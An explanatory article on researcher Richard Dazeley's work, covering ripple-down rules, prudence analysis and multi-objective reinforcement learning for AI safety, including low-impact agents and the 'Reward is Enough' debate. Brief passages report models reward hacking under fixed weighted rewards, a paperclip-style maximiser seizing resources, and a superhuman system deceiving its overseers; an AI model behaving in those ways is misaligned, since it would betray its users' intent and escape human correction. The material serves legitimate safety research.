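# Richard Dazeley on multi-objective reinforcement learning for human-aligned AI

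## Richard Dazeley's career and the basics of learning from several rewards

Richard Dazeley is a professor of information technology at Deakin University in Geelong, Australia. He works mainly on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it more reward over time. Most researchers in the field use a scalar reward, which is a single number. Dazeley belongs to a group that uses a vector reward, which is a list of numbers, one for each objective. This approach is called multi-objective reinforcement learning, and since a 2018 paper the group has argued that AI systems need it to serve human interests safely. Peter Vamplew of Federation University is first author of most of the multi-objective papers, and Dazeley leads much of the work on agents that explain themselves.

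Dazeley took his bachelor's degree and doctorate at the University of Tasmania, where he also tutored from 1998 to 2005. According to his Deakin University profile, *Professor Richard Dazeley*, he then worked as a software developer in Hobart, spent 2007 to 2018 at the University of Ballarat and its successor, Federation University, and moved to Deakin. He headed the information technology discipline at Federation, and in 2016 the Australian Computer Society named him its ICT Educator of the Year. He later directed two degree programmes at Deakin.

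### Ripple-down rules

His doctoral thesis, *To the Knowledge Frontier and Beyond* (2007), belongs to an older branch of AI, expert systems, which are programs that hold a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. Usually, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed the specialist at length and wrote everything down in advance. Builders gave little thought to maintaining the rules afterwards, as Richards (2009) recounts in *Two Decades of Ripple Down Rules Research*. In 1988, Paul Compton and a colleague proposed ripple-down rules, which remove the need for the engineer. The expert works through cases and corrects the program when it is wrong.

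Dazeley's *An Expert System Methodology for SMEs and NPOs* (2008) sets out the steps, which can be shown with a made-up charity that sorts its email. The program starts with one rule, which sends every message to general enquiries. The first email is about opening hours, so this is correct. The second contains an invoice, so the expert rejects "general enquiries" and enters "accounts". The program then lists the differences between this email and the earlier one stored with the faulty rule (its "cornerstone case"): the word "invoice", an attachment and a company address. The expert ticks "invoice". The program adds an exception under the first rule, *if "invoice", then accounts*, and stores the email as the new rule's cornerstone case.

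A week later, a supplier writes about an unpaid invoice and mentions a solicitor. The program chooses accounts, but the expert wants the director to see the email. This time the expert compares it with the stored invoice email and ticks "solicitor" as the difference. The new rule goes under the invoice rule, so the program tries it only on emails that match the invoice rule. A solicitor's email about a bequest therefore still goes to general enquiries.

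The new rule cannot change how the earlier invoice email is handled, because the expert built it only from features that the earlier email lacks. Nobody has to search the rules for the source of the error, and the three-hundredth correction takes the same steps as the third. However, an expert who thinks that *every* solicitor's letter should go to the director will have to repeat the correction when one arrives without an invoice.

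The original method gives one conclusion per case. In his 1996 doctoral thesis, Byeong Ho Kang developed a version that can give several, so that an email could go to both accounts and the director. Kang later worked at the University of Tasmania, and he and Dazeley published together from 2003.

### Prudence analysis

Dazeley himself points out a flaw in this approach. The expert must check every answer, yet organisations build such systems partly in case the expert leaves. In prudence analysis, the program is meant to warn its user when a case probably lies outside its knowledge. Dazeley and Kang were working on this by 2004, when they published *Detecting the Knowledge Frontier*.

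Dazeley and Kang's *Generalising Symbolic Knowledge in Online Classification and Prediction* (2009) describes a hybrid method that joins a neural network to the rule tree. Each rule that fires switches on one input of the network, which learns what combinations of rules tend to mean, including patterns that the expert never put into words. Because the tree keeps growing, the network needs new inputs without losing what it has already learned. The method connects each new input directly to the output and calculates the weight that fixes the current error in one step. In their worked example, the signal reaching the output was 3.0 and the right answer called for −1.8, so the new connection gets a weight of −4.8. The new input's other connections start at zero so that they don't disturb what the network already knows.

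For prudence analysis, the network learns to classify cases alongside the tree, and a disagreement between the two triggers a warning. On GARVAN, the most complex of three test datasets, Dazeley reports 92.9% accuracy, slightly above the 91.7% for the earlier warning system in Compton and Preston's *Knowledge Based Systems That Have Some Idea of Their Limits* (1996). "Accuracy" here means the share of the tree's mistakes that drew a warning, as the raw percentages confirm. On a chess dataset, the older system did slightly better, 81.3% to 80.0%.

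Most of the warnings were false alarms. On GARVAN, about 17 cases in every 100 triggered a warning, and the tree was wrong in fewer than two of those. Still, checking 17 cases is much less work than checking 100. A user who wants more safety can change one setting and catch 99.93% of mistakes, but then just over half of all cases trigger warnings. The network also trains only on cases that triggered a warning, since the expert sees no others, so it gets no feedback on the mistakes it misses.

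The Ballarat researchers kept working with the idea for years. In *Evaluating Accuracy in Prudence Analysis for Cyber Security*, Maruatona, Vamplew and colleagues, including Dazeley, combined two kinds of prudence analysis into one (2017). The group later reused ripple-down rules to store human advice to learning agents.

### Learning from more than one reward

By 2009, two years after he arrived in Ballarat, Dazeley was also publishing with Vamplew on multi-objective reinforcement learning, his second line of research.

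A robot that carries parcels across an office building needs a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as which way to turn at a junction. It might receive a reward of −1 for every minute that passes. Its *return* is the total reward it collects over a delivery, often with later rewards discounted to count for less. Its *Q-value* for turning left at the lobby is its estimate of the return that will follow. The robot improves these estimates with each trip, and once they are good, it can take the action with the highest Q-value.

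Now suppose it is clumsy and bumps into people. The designer could subtract points for bumps from the same number, but would have to settle beforehand how many minutes a bump is worth. With a vector reward the two stay apart: −1 in the first place for each minute, −1 in the second for each bump. Returns and Q-values become lists as well, and "the highest" no longer has an obvious meaning. Say the robot has four routes:

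| Route | Minutes | Bumps | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobby | 4 | 3 | (−4, −3) |
| Side corridor | 7 | 1 | (−7, −1) |
| Loading bay | 9 | 2 | (−9, −2) |
| Around the outside | 10 | 0 | (−10, 0) |

The loading bay can be ruled out because the side corridor is both faster and safer. The other three form the *Pareto front*, the set of options that cannot be improved on one objective without getting worse on another.

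To choose among them, one needs a *utility function*, which turns the list of returns into a single number measuring how good the result is for the user. The simplest kind, *linear weighting*, multiplies each return by a fixed weight and adds the results. If a bump counts as one minute, the lobby is the best route. At two minutes the side corridor is best, and at five the route around the outside is best. A utility function can also take other forms, such as "never more than one bump, and otherwise as fast as possible".

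### The 2013 survey

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013), on which Dazeley was the fourth of four authors, addresses why an agent should learn from several rewards instead of combining them into one number at the start and using ordinary reinforcement learning. In a shorter companion paper, *Why Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning?*, the same four researchers accept that the utility a user gets from a policy is a single number. They argue that it may be impossible, infeasible or undesirable to specify that number when the agent has to learn.

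Combining the rewards into a single scalar reward is impossible if the weights are not known yet, as when the building's owner will decide next month how much a bump matters. It is infeasible if the owner can't assign a number to a bump but could choose from a list of routes with their results. It can be undesirable even when the utility function is known exactly. A rule such as "never more than one bump" depends on the whole trip, so there is no fixed penalty to apply at each step, and converting the problem to a scalar reward can make it harder to solve.

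Roijers and colleagues show that the agent may need to learn a single policy, a Pareto front or the convex hull, a smaller set of policies that are optimal under some linear weighting of the rewards. The choice depends on which of the three situations applies, the shape of the utility function and the kind of policy the user will allow.

The robot example shows why the shape matters. If the side corridor takes nine minutes instead, no linear weighting will ever choose it. The outside route scores better than the corridor if a bump counts as more than one minute of travel time, and the lobby scores better if a bump counts as less than two and a half. But the side corridor is still on the Pareto front, and it is the route the owner with the one-bump limit wants.

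The kind of policy matters too. In a 2009 paper, Vamplew, Dazeley and two colleagues studied *mixture policies*, where the agent picks one of several fixed policies at random before each episode. A robot that takes the lobby on a third of its trips and the outside route on the rest averages eight minutes and one bump, which is better than the slowed side corridor. But no single trip matches that average, and one in three still has three bumps.

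The advice to start from what is known about the user and derive from it what the agent must learn is called the utility-based approach. The thesis *Addressing the Issue of Stochastic Environments and Local Decision-Making* (2022) credits the approach to the survey and describes a trend towards it, because a full Pareto front is usually large and takes a lot of computation to find. The approach needs some knowledge of the user, which is often missing. The method in *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) assumes only that more of each objective is better, so it tries to find the whole front.

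### The group and its funding

According to the speaker's biography for the talk *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough*, Vamplew co-founded the Federation Learning Agents Group, which grew into the Australian Responsible Autonomous Agents Collective as its interests shifted and people at other universities joined. Dazeley co-founded the Collective, which brings together academics and students from Federation, Deakin and the University of New South Wales.

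The group worked on multi-objective AI before turning to AI safety. In Federation University's *Safety in the Spotlight as AI Booms*, Vamplew recalls working on multi-objective AI around 2015, when prominent figures signed an open letter on AI's effects on society. He thought the approach suited AI safety because the more objectives a system has to account for, the less room it has to exploit a loophole in any one of them. In 2022 he and Dazeley became the first Australians in the AI safety community of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks.

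Funding for this work has been modest. In February 2024 the charity Founders Pledge gave USD 83,000. Federation University's *Improving the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) puts the grant at $127,000, roughly the same sum in Australian dollars, and names Vamplew and their colleague Cameron Foale as the recipients, with the Collective as collaborators. The grant paid for a research assistant to begin on "very small problems". One idea under study was the low-impact agent, which does its task while limiting unneeded changes to its surroundings. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner may move a chair but should put it back. By comparison, the largest grant Deakin University lists for Dazeley is $529,864 from the Asian Office of Aerospace Research and Development, for learning from human feedback.

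Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley also sought money through the funding website Manifund for a second safety project, *Mitigating Reward Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning Using Multiple Independent Reward Specifications*. It starts from the finding that even experienced practitioners often write reward functions that fail to capture what they want. The three researchers proposed having several people independently write a reward function for the same task. The agent would receive these rewards as a single vector, and a utility function would combine them, for example by maximising the lowest score. The idea was inspired by NASA, which in the late 1980s had separate teams write the same software on the theory that they would make different mistakes.

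They planned a sensible test. They would compare the combined agent with agents trained on each person's reward alone, using tasks where the true goal is known but hidden from the agent.

This approach depends on the designers' mistakes being independent. If five engineers all forget to penalise the delivery robot for blocking a fire exit, taking the worst of their five scores won't help. The applicants list shared mistakes as one of two main ways to fail, but think them very unlikely, citing an earlier study of human reward designers. Another problem they mention is that people score on different scales. If one designer's rewards run to 100 and another's to 1, the lowest score will nearly always be the second designer's. Manifund's page gives no outcome, so the idea remains a proposal.

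### Influence on other researchers

Deakin's profile calls Dazeley one of the founders of multi-objective reinforcement learning. The university has an interest in promoting its staff, but other researchers' reference lists give the claim some support. *It's a Matter of Timescale* (August 2026) cites the group's 2013 survey, its 2009 paper on mixture policies and a later one on random environments. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (June 2026) cites the survey and a 2011 paper by Vamplew, Dazeley and others on how to evaluate multi-objective algorithms. *Divide and Conquer* (2024), which presents a method for finding Pareto fronts, also cites the 2011 paper. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), which is a little further from the field, cites both the survey and the moral philosopher Derek Parfit.

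Dazeley's individual contribution to this work is hard to identify. Vamplew led the 2009 and 2011 papers, and Diederik Roijers led the survey. Another standard reference, *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021), has eighteen authors, including Dazeley.

Citations are also weaker evidence than adoption, which appears limited in the training of large language models. Developers now combine many rewards, such as those for correctness, style and safety. According to *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they commonly use a fixed weighted sum, which is the same as linear weighting. The paper also reports that a fixed sum can lead a model to take shortcuts even when each reward is sound, because quite different combinations of scores can add up to the same total.

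## The case that aligned AI needs several objectives

In the delivery robot example, no linear weighting of minutes and bumps selects the slowed side corridor, even when the robot's owner wants that route. Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018) argue in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* that designers face the same difficulty when they try to make an AI system behave well. Other researchers had already proposed ethical, legal and safety-based frameworks for constraining AI. These frameworks differ widely, but all require the system to weigh factors that may conflict, such as a patient's health and right to refuse treatment.

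Safety involves this kind of conflict too. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Richard Dazeley* page, Dazeley writes that an autonomous car "that behaves entirely safely will never go anywhere". Some risk is therefore necessary, and he thinks designers have to determine how much is acceptable, keep the system within that limit and make sure it can explain its behaviour.

### From conflicting factors to a choice

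The 2018 paper's next step is to write each factor as a utility, a number for how well an action does on that factor. Under the usual approach, maximum expected utility, the agent takes the action with the highest expected value of one overall utility. With linear weighting, this is:

U(a) = w₁V₁(a) + w₂V₂(a) + … + wₙVₙ(a)

Here Vᵢ(a) is the expected score of action *a* on factor *i*, and wᵢ is the weight of that factor.

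The paper's example is a care robot that must balance a patient's compliance with treatment against their autonomy. Suppose the patient doesn't want to take a pill and the robot has three options. The options and scores below are only illustrative.

| Action | Treatment compliance | Patient autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Insist | 1.0 | 0 |
| Persuade | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Ask once | 0.5 | 1.0 |

If compliance has weight *w* and autonomy has weight 1 − *w*, insisting scores *w*, persuading scores 0.5 + 0.2*w*, and asking once scores 1 − 0.5*w*. Persuading beats insisting only if *w* is below 0.625 and beats asking once only if *w* is above 0.714, so no weight makes persuading the best option. A designer who slowly raises *w* will see the robot switch from asking once to insisting at two-thirds, and may never learn that persuading was available as a compromise.

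Vamplew, Dazeley and their co-authors propose keeping the scores apart and choosing with a non-linear rule. One such rule is thresholded lexicographic ordering (TLO), which brings one objective up to a set level and then maximises the next. With a threshold *T* on the first objective, action *a* is better than action *b* if

min(V₁(a), T) > min(V₁(b), T),

or if those two values are equal and V₂(a) > V₂(b). Anything above the threshold counts as no better than the threshold itself. With more objectives, the designer ranks them and gives each one except the last a threshold.

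If autonomy comes first, with a threshold of 0.5, insisting scores 0 and drops out. Persuading and asking once both count as 0.5, so compliance decides between them, and persuading wins by 0.7 to 0.5. Somebody still has to choose the threshold, and 0.6 would make the robot ask once. But every threshold above 0 and up to 0.5 leads to persuasion, whereas no weight does.

The paper describes other uses for a vector of utilities. To treat people fairly, a designer can give each person an objective and have the agent choose whatever leaves the worst-off person best off, a rule known as maximin. A threshold on the task limits how hard the agent pursues it, so a machine asked for a thousand paperclips gains nothing by making more. The designer can also include several people's reward functions for the same task to guard against mistakes, which is the idea behind the later Manifund proposal. If people's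 preferences change, the designer can replace the decision rule without discarding what the agent has learned about each objective.

### The dispute over "Reward is Enough"

Three years later, Silver, Singh and two colleagues at DeepMind proposed a much simpler picture in *Reward is enough* (2021), in which intelligence and the abilities that come with it can arise from maximising reward in a rich environment. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger still has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals about the location. AlphaZero, a program rewarded in Go only for winning, learned openings and tactics that earlier researchers had treated as separate problems.

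"Reward is enough" suggests that the choice of reward hardly matters. An agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help and eventually build a corporation that collects pebbles.

"Reward is Enough" offers a hypothesis about where abilities come from and does not recommend pebble collecting as a goal. A footnote distinguishes this hypothesis from Sutton's older "reward hypothesis", that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. But the paper does specify a scalar reward, which it says can represent "weighted combinations of objectives". It also treats multi-objective learning as a special case whose solutions do not usually generalise.

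*Scalar Reward is Not Enough* is a reply by twelve authors, including Dazeley and the first author, Vamplew. They accept that a scalar reward could produce knowledge, learning and imitation, but deny that it is the general case. They argue that a single reward is a vector of length one, so methods for vectors also cover scalars. This shows that vectors are more general only if some problems with several rewards can't be turned into equivalent problems with one. Otherwise, methods for scalars would cover vectors too.

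The reply also appeals to biology. Evolution selects for reproduction alone, but animals have separate drives for food, water, safety and company, and the body tracks even its salt intake through taste, digestion and the blood. The brain values food more when the animal is hungry, so the relative weights of the drives are not fixed.

However, a changing exchange rate is compatible with a scalar reward, which could be higher for food when the animal is hungry. In the comments on *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment*, a forum post about later work by Silver and Sutton, the post's author describes the brain as having one reward function with many terms. In this view, whether a prisoner gives up a secret under torture depends on the balance between pain and the wish for others' admiration. The biological evidence fits both a single scalar reward and several separate rewards.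 The reply acknowledges that an agent with a scalar reward might develop several internal ones, but argues that building them in is more practical.

Its argument about safety is stronger. The pebble collector closely resembles the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine enslaves humanity and uses every available resource to make paperclips. Silver and colleagues presented the pebble collector's growing reach as a success and did not discuss the danger. A separate safety objective would at least give the agent a reason to limit that reach.

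However, a vector does not protect against a danger that the designers forgot to include. The twelve authors also concede that a superhuman system might deceive its overseers or be too complex for them to understand, and that several objectives would not guarantee control.

The disagreement predates both papers. In the forum post *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley recall that after they gave a talk on multi-objective reinforcement learning in 2015, Sutton told them that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

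### What a scalar reward can express

Sutton's view is stronger than the care robot example suggests, because that example counts against linear weighting, and a scalar reward can be non-linear. For example, a reward could be the lowest of several scores. A designer could also reproduce TLO's choice in the care robot example with a scalar reward. TLO ranks the robot's options, from best to worst, as persuade, ask once and insist. If the designer awards these 3, 2 and 1 points, a robot that maximises points will persuade.

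The twelve authors say that no scalar can represent a lexicographic ordering, in which any gain on the first objective outweighs every gain on the second. This is true when the scores vary continuously, because each level of the first objective needs its own interval on the number line and there are too many levels to fit. If the list of options is finite, a scalar can always represent the ordering.

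A scalar reward can fall short when the robot may choose at random. Suppose it flips a coin each day between insisting and asking once. It averages 0.75 on compliance and 0.5 on autonomy, so it meets the threshold and beats persuading on compliance. If the designer applies TLO to these averages, the coin flip ranks above persuading, which ranks above both insisting and asking once. No scalar reward can reproduce this ranking, because the coin flip's average reward can't exceed the reward of the better action.

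A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that a scalar Markov reward can rank all policies in the same order as a given rule for combining average returns only if that rule is equivalent to a linear weighting. No such reward can reproduce the rankings given by maximin, lexicographic orderings or a rule almost identical to TLO, except in trivial cases such as when one objective is always the lowest. They cite the twelve-author reply and agree that using several rewards extends what a designer can ask for, but note that the reply's arguments were qualitative.

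But hardly anyone would want a care robot that overrides its patient every other day. Persuading the patient is a compromise that does worse than a coin flip if the robot is judged on average results, but it is the right choice if how the robot treats the patient each time matters. In that case, a scalar reward based on the utility of each day's result can lead the robot to choose persuasion.

Skalse and Abate also show that for any fixed, non-random policy, a designer can find a scalar reward that makes it optimal. They give this little weight because training rarely finds the best policy, so a reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly.

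A separate problem arises when a task depends on what the agent did earlier. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) found tasks that no Markov reward can express. Singh and Precup co-wrote both this paper and "Reward is Enough". The following made-up case has the same structure as one of the paper's counterexamples. A robot drives down two corridors and must keep to the same side in both, either left or right. If a Markov reward makes left–left and right–right both optimal, then left is an optimal choice in the first corridor and right is an optimal choice in the second, so left–right is optimal too. The robot can avoid this if its state includes which side it took earlier. The paper also gives efficient algorithms that determine whether a Markov reward can express a task and, if so, construct one.

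In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) give the exact conditions under which Sutton's hypothesis holds. A scalar Markov reward can represent someone's preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. The first four are the standard ones for expected utility. The fifth requires, roughly, that how much better one future is than another doesn't depend on the past, apart from discounting.

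The delivery robot's owner allows at most one bump per trip, so a bump matters far more if the robot has already had one. This breaks the fifth axiom, but the designer can fix the problem by adding a count of bumps to the state.

Suppose the limit applies to the *average* over many trips. The owner prefers going outside to going through the lobby. But going through the lobby on a third of trips is better than always going outside, because it is faster and keeps the average within the limit. This breaks the axiom of independence, according to which replacing part of a mixture with a worse option can't improve the mixture, and a longer memory doesn't fix the problem.

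Bowling and colleagues treat the axioms as conditions of rational preference, so a defender of scalar rewards could call the owner irrational. That seems too harsh, because a factory manager working under an annual emissions limit has the same kind of preference.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raises the more philosophical problem that a scalar reward rules out goals that are incomparable or have no common measure, as some people think is true of justice and mercy. Separate rewards at least keep such goals apart until someone has to choose. But a rule such as TLO still ranks every option, so an agent that acts on it alone has also decided how the goals compare.

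### The practical costs

If a scalar reward can express most goals that concern single episodes, the case for vector rewards depends largely on which is easier to specify and learn. The forum post has three main arguments on this point.

One problem with combining the objectives into a single scalar reward is that the reward becomes sparse. Suppose the agent must reach a threshold on one objective. Its running total may pass the threshold and later fall below it, so Vamplew and colleagues reason that the designer can calculate the scalar only when the episode ends. Until then the agent receives zero reward, so it learns slowly. It also needs an augmented state that includes the rewards received so far.

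The delay is avoidable, however. Bowling and colleagues describe a reward that equals the change in utility at each step, which adds up to the same total. For the one-bump limit, this could mean −1 per minute and a large penalty at the second bump. The point about running totals in the forum post is better. If the agent has to track every objective anyway, there is little reason to let it learn only from their combination.

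Another argument is that multi-objective agents can adapt faster. When its reward changes, an agent trained on a scalar reward needs new experience before it can behave well again, even if it has kept a good model of its surroundings. An agent that has learned about each objective separately can prepare policies for many utility functions and switch between them almost at once. This argument seems to deserve the most weight of the three, since people's priorities do change. But the agent can adapt this way only for objectives that were in its reward vector from the start.

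The last argument is that several rewards and a utility function are easier to write correctly than one complicated scalar reward. The three researchers present this partly as their opinion. They also cite their own experiments on side effects, in which using a single objective took much more tuning to find a safe policy for some problems.

An independent experiment supports the complaint about weights. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) used a test problem in which a submarine seeks treasure, with more valuable treasure farther away. The problem has ten best trade-offs between value and time, arranged so that linear weighting should miss those between the two extremes. Linear weighting found only the extremes when tested with eleven weightings. A non-linear rule that measures the distance from an ideal point found only three trade-offs, while Pareto Q-learning,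 which searches for the whole Pareto front at once, found nine.

A non-linear rule does not guarantee better results. In a larger problem with three objectives, linear weighting found 12 solutions and the non-linear rule found 9. Pareto Q-learning, otherwise the most successful method, could not handle the number of states. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley admit that multi-objective methods generally need more computation, especially as the number of objectives grows, and that the software for them is less developed. They estimate that the field accounts for less than 1% of research on reinforcement learning.

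### Silver and Sutton's later proposal

Silver and Sutton, who co-wrote "Reward is Enough", have since moved some way towards using many signals. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they acknowledge that a single reward signal does not seem to suit a general-purpose AI that users can steer. They suggest a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs a scalar reward. If a user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's feedback then adjusts the combination and helps correct mistakes.

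This answers part of the group's criticism. A neural network can combine signals non-linearly, and because its input includes past interactions, it could count bumps. But the agent still learns from one number. Suppose the user injures a knee and now cares more about sleep than steps. The network can change the reward, but the agent must then learn which actions earn the new reward. An agent with separate estimates for sleep and steps could change its plan immediately, although it would have no estimate of strain on the knee unless someone had made that an objective too.

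## Building agents with several objectives

A separate safety reward covers only the dangers its designer thought of. One way to cover more dangers is to penalise disturbance in general, and Dazeley's group used this approach to build low-impact agents. In *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2021), the agent gets one reward for its task and another for leaving its surroundings as it found them. Vamplew wrote the software and ran the experiments, and Dazeley worked on the concept and the method.

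The underlying idea comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) by Amodei and others. Knocking things over is usually bad whatever the task, so a single penalty might cover many harms that nobody listed.

### The impact reward

The agent's surroundings have a *potential*, a score of how far the world has been disturbed. Zero means undisturbed, and lower numbers mean more disturbance. If Φ(s) is the potential of state *s*, the impact reward for moving from *s* to *s′* is

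Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose an open door has a potential of −1 and a closed door has a potential of 0. The agent gets a reward of −1 for opening the door, 0 for walking through, and +1 for closing it. Without discounting, the total reward for an episode is the final potential minus the starting one, because the steps in between cancel out. An agent that undoes a disturbance gets its point back but gains nothing by opening and closing the door repeatedly. A penalty on every change would work badly because it would also punish the agent for closing the door.

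The agent calculates the potential from what it observes, so nobody has to write a new safety reward for each task. However, the agent receives no penalty for a disturbance that doesn't show up in its observations.

One of the test problems, Doors, is a small grid where the agent can reach its goal through doors or by a longer corridor. It earns 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 per move. The experimenters also keep a performance score, hidden from the agent, that subtracts a further 10 if the agent leaves a door open. This penalty represents something the designer cares about but forgot to put in the task reward.

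| Route | Moves | Task reward | Impact reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the doors, leaving them open | 6 | 44 | −1 | 34 |
| Around by the corridor | 10 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Through the doors, closing them | 8 | 42 | 0 | 42 |

An agent that learns only from the task reward takes the six-move route and gets the worst hidden score. With TLO, the designer can put impact first and set its threshold to 0. That rules out leaving the doors open, and the agent then chooses the eight-move route over the ten-move one because its task reward is higher.

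Linear weighting also finds the best route here if a point of impact counts for more than two moves. But the weight has to change with the layout. If leaving the doors open saved twelve moves, a weight of three would be too low, whereas the threshold could stay at 0.

### Agents that stop acting

In another test, which involves chance, the agent must carry two bottles along a row of five tiles, for 25 points each. It can take both at once, but then on each of the three tiles in between it has a 10% chance of dropping one, or about 27% overall. Making two trips takes eight more moves. The hidden score subtracts 50 for each bottle left on the ground, an average loss of about 14 points if dropped bottles stay there, so two trips are better. In one version the agent can pick up a dropped bottle and restore the potential, while in the other the bottle breaks. Both versions are now in a public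 software library, documented in the Farama Foundation's *Breakable-Bottles*.

The group compared its agents with an ordinary Q-learning agent, which learns from the task reward alone. TLO could find policies that did the task with little impact, but some agents stopped doing anything useful during training. While exploring, they got into situations where every action that would finish the task was too likely to break the impact limit, which took priority over the task. The problem faded as they explored less and stopped getting into such situations.

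Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2023), who were outside the group, tested whether a smooth utility function would avoid this. Their most successful function converts each objective's value *x* as follows and adds the results:

- ln(x + 1) if *x* is above 0
- 1 − e⁻ˣ otherwise

A value of 2 adds about 1.1, while a value of −2 subtracts about 6.4, so the agent is strongly averse to losses on either objective. It never ignores the task completely, whereas a TLO agent does so until it meets its impact limit.

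Agents trained for 5,000 episodes on Doors, the two bottle problems and a box-pushing puzzle, then went through 100 test episodes. Each experiment was repeated 100 times. The smooth function often did better than TLO during training. With breakable bottles, some TLO agents stalled at around episode 2,000 and caught up only at around 4,000. By the end of training, though, TLO performed optimally on all four tasks in their original form.

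Smith and colleagues expected the smooth function to do especially well when they multiplied the rewards by factors from 0.01 to 100, because a threshold suits only one scale. The results gave little support for this. When they rescaled the impact reward, the smooth function beat TLO in five of sixteen cases and lost in two. The smooth function seems the better choice if mistakes during training are serious, while TLO suits tasks with a firm limit on impact. This evidence all comes from very small problems.

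### Average results and single episodes

When chance affects the outcome, a designer must decide whether a limit applies to each episode or to the average. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* distinguishes two criteria. If **R** is the vector of returns from an episode, *u* is the utility function and E means the average over episodes, they are:

- Scalarised expected return (SER): u(E[**R**])
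- Expected scalarised return (ESR): E[u(**R**)]

SER suits a delivery company that cares about average fuel use and delivery time over thousands of trips. ESR suits a patient choosing a treatment, who gets one outcome and cannot average it with other people's. The two criteria always rank policies the same way under linear weighting, but they can rank them differently when the utility is non-linear.

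Sometimes neither SER nor ESR is enough. *It's a matter of timescale*, which Vamplew co-wrote without Dazeley, considers workers who handle toxic substances. A large dose can injure someone in a day, smaller doses can add up over a month, and long-term average exposure matters too. An employer has to limit all three, but SER covers only the long-term average, and ESR covers only the total for each episode, which is a month in this example.

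An agent with non-linear utility may also need to remember its rewards. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) gives a two-step example. The agent first receives (4, 0) or (0, 4) at random, then chooses between the same two rewards. Its utility is the lower of its totals for the two objectives.

An augmented state lets the agent remember the first reward, so it can choose the other one and finish with (4, 4), for a utility of 4 every time. Without that memory, it will match the first reward half the time and finish with (8, 0) or (0, 8), for a utility of 0, so its average utility is 2.

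This creates a problem that Vamplew and Foale say earlier work overlooked. An agent with an augmented state needs rewards for as long as it operates, whereas an ordinary agent needs them only while it is learning. A robot might learn to fold clothes in a laboratory where motion-capture sensors and thermal cameras measure its rewards, but a customer's house won't have that equipment.

Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to predict the rewards. But when the reward is random and the agent can't observe which one it received, the model can predict only the average. In the example, it would predict (2, 2) for the first step, which doesn't help the agent choose what to do next. If another route always gives (3, 3), the agent should take it, because a utility of 3 is better than an average of 2. An agent trained on the true rewards would not have learned to take that route. Designers who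 expect to rely on a reward model after deployment should therefore also use it in training.

The low-impact agent largely avoids the problem. Its accumulated impact reward depends only on the starting and current potentials, so it can work out the total by observing its current state.

### Random environments

A harder problem arises under SER, and memory doesn't solve it. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that when actions have random results, a Q-learning agent may settle on a policy that is worse than another on one objective and no better on any.

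The example is Space Traders, in which a ship takes goods to another planet and returns with the payment. On each leg it can take a slow route that never fails, a direct route that fails 10% of the time, or a teleporter that takes no time but fails 15% of the time. The owner wants an average success rate of at least 88% and, subject to that, the shortest average time. Only three plans meet the limit:

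| Outward leg | Return leg | Success rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Slow | 90% | 14.5 |
| Slow | Direct | 90% | 19.9 |
| Slow | Slow | 100% | 22 |

The first plan is best, but the agent tends to learn the second. By the time it chooses a return route, it has survived the outward leg, so the direct route appears to have a 90% chance of success. The agent takes that route because it is faster than the slow one and its apparent success rate is above the limit. Going direct both ways would succeed only 81% of the time, which is below the limit, so the agent has to take the slow route out. To find the best plan, it would have to count the trips on which it never reached the other planet.

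Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2021) found in *The impact of environmental stochasticity on value-based multiobjective reinforcement learning* that when rewards are random, an agent using SER should keep a record of the expected rewards for its actions so far, instead of the rewards it received. One lucky reward doesn't change a policy's average, so it shouldn't change the agent's next choice. This still doesn't solve Space Traders, because the record covers only the current trip.

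In *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024), Ding, Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues tried three remedies. They ran each method 20 times with a fixed learning rate and 20 times with one that shrank to zero. The learning rate sets how far a new result moves an estimate. The table shows how many runs ended with the best plan.

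| Method | Fixed rate | Shrinking rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard multi-objective Q-learning | 1 | 0 |
| Added penalty for failed trips | 10 | 20 |
| Record of averages over all trips | 15 | 20 |
| Choice of a whole plan before leaving | 14 | 20 |

The shrinking rate helps because it removes noise. With a fixed rate, a few lucky trips can lift the estimate for the 81% plan above the limit, and TLO then ranks it first because it is faster. With the standard method, less noise leads the agent to learn the wrong plan in all 20 runs.

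These remedies have limits despite their perfect scores in the last column. When Ding and colleagues added an intermediate stop to the direct outward route, the penalty method never found the best plan. When they changed the travel times so that the slow–direct plan became best, the method that records averages still chose direct–slow in 15 of 20 runs, and in all 20 with a shrinking rate. Choosing a whole plan in advance removes the underlying problem, but the number of plans grows too quickly with the number of states. With three actions, there are 9 plans for two states and 59,049 for ten.

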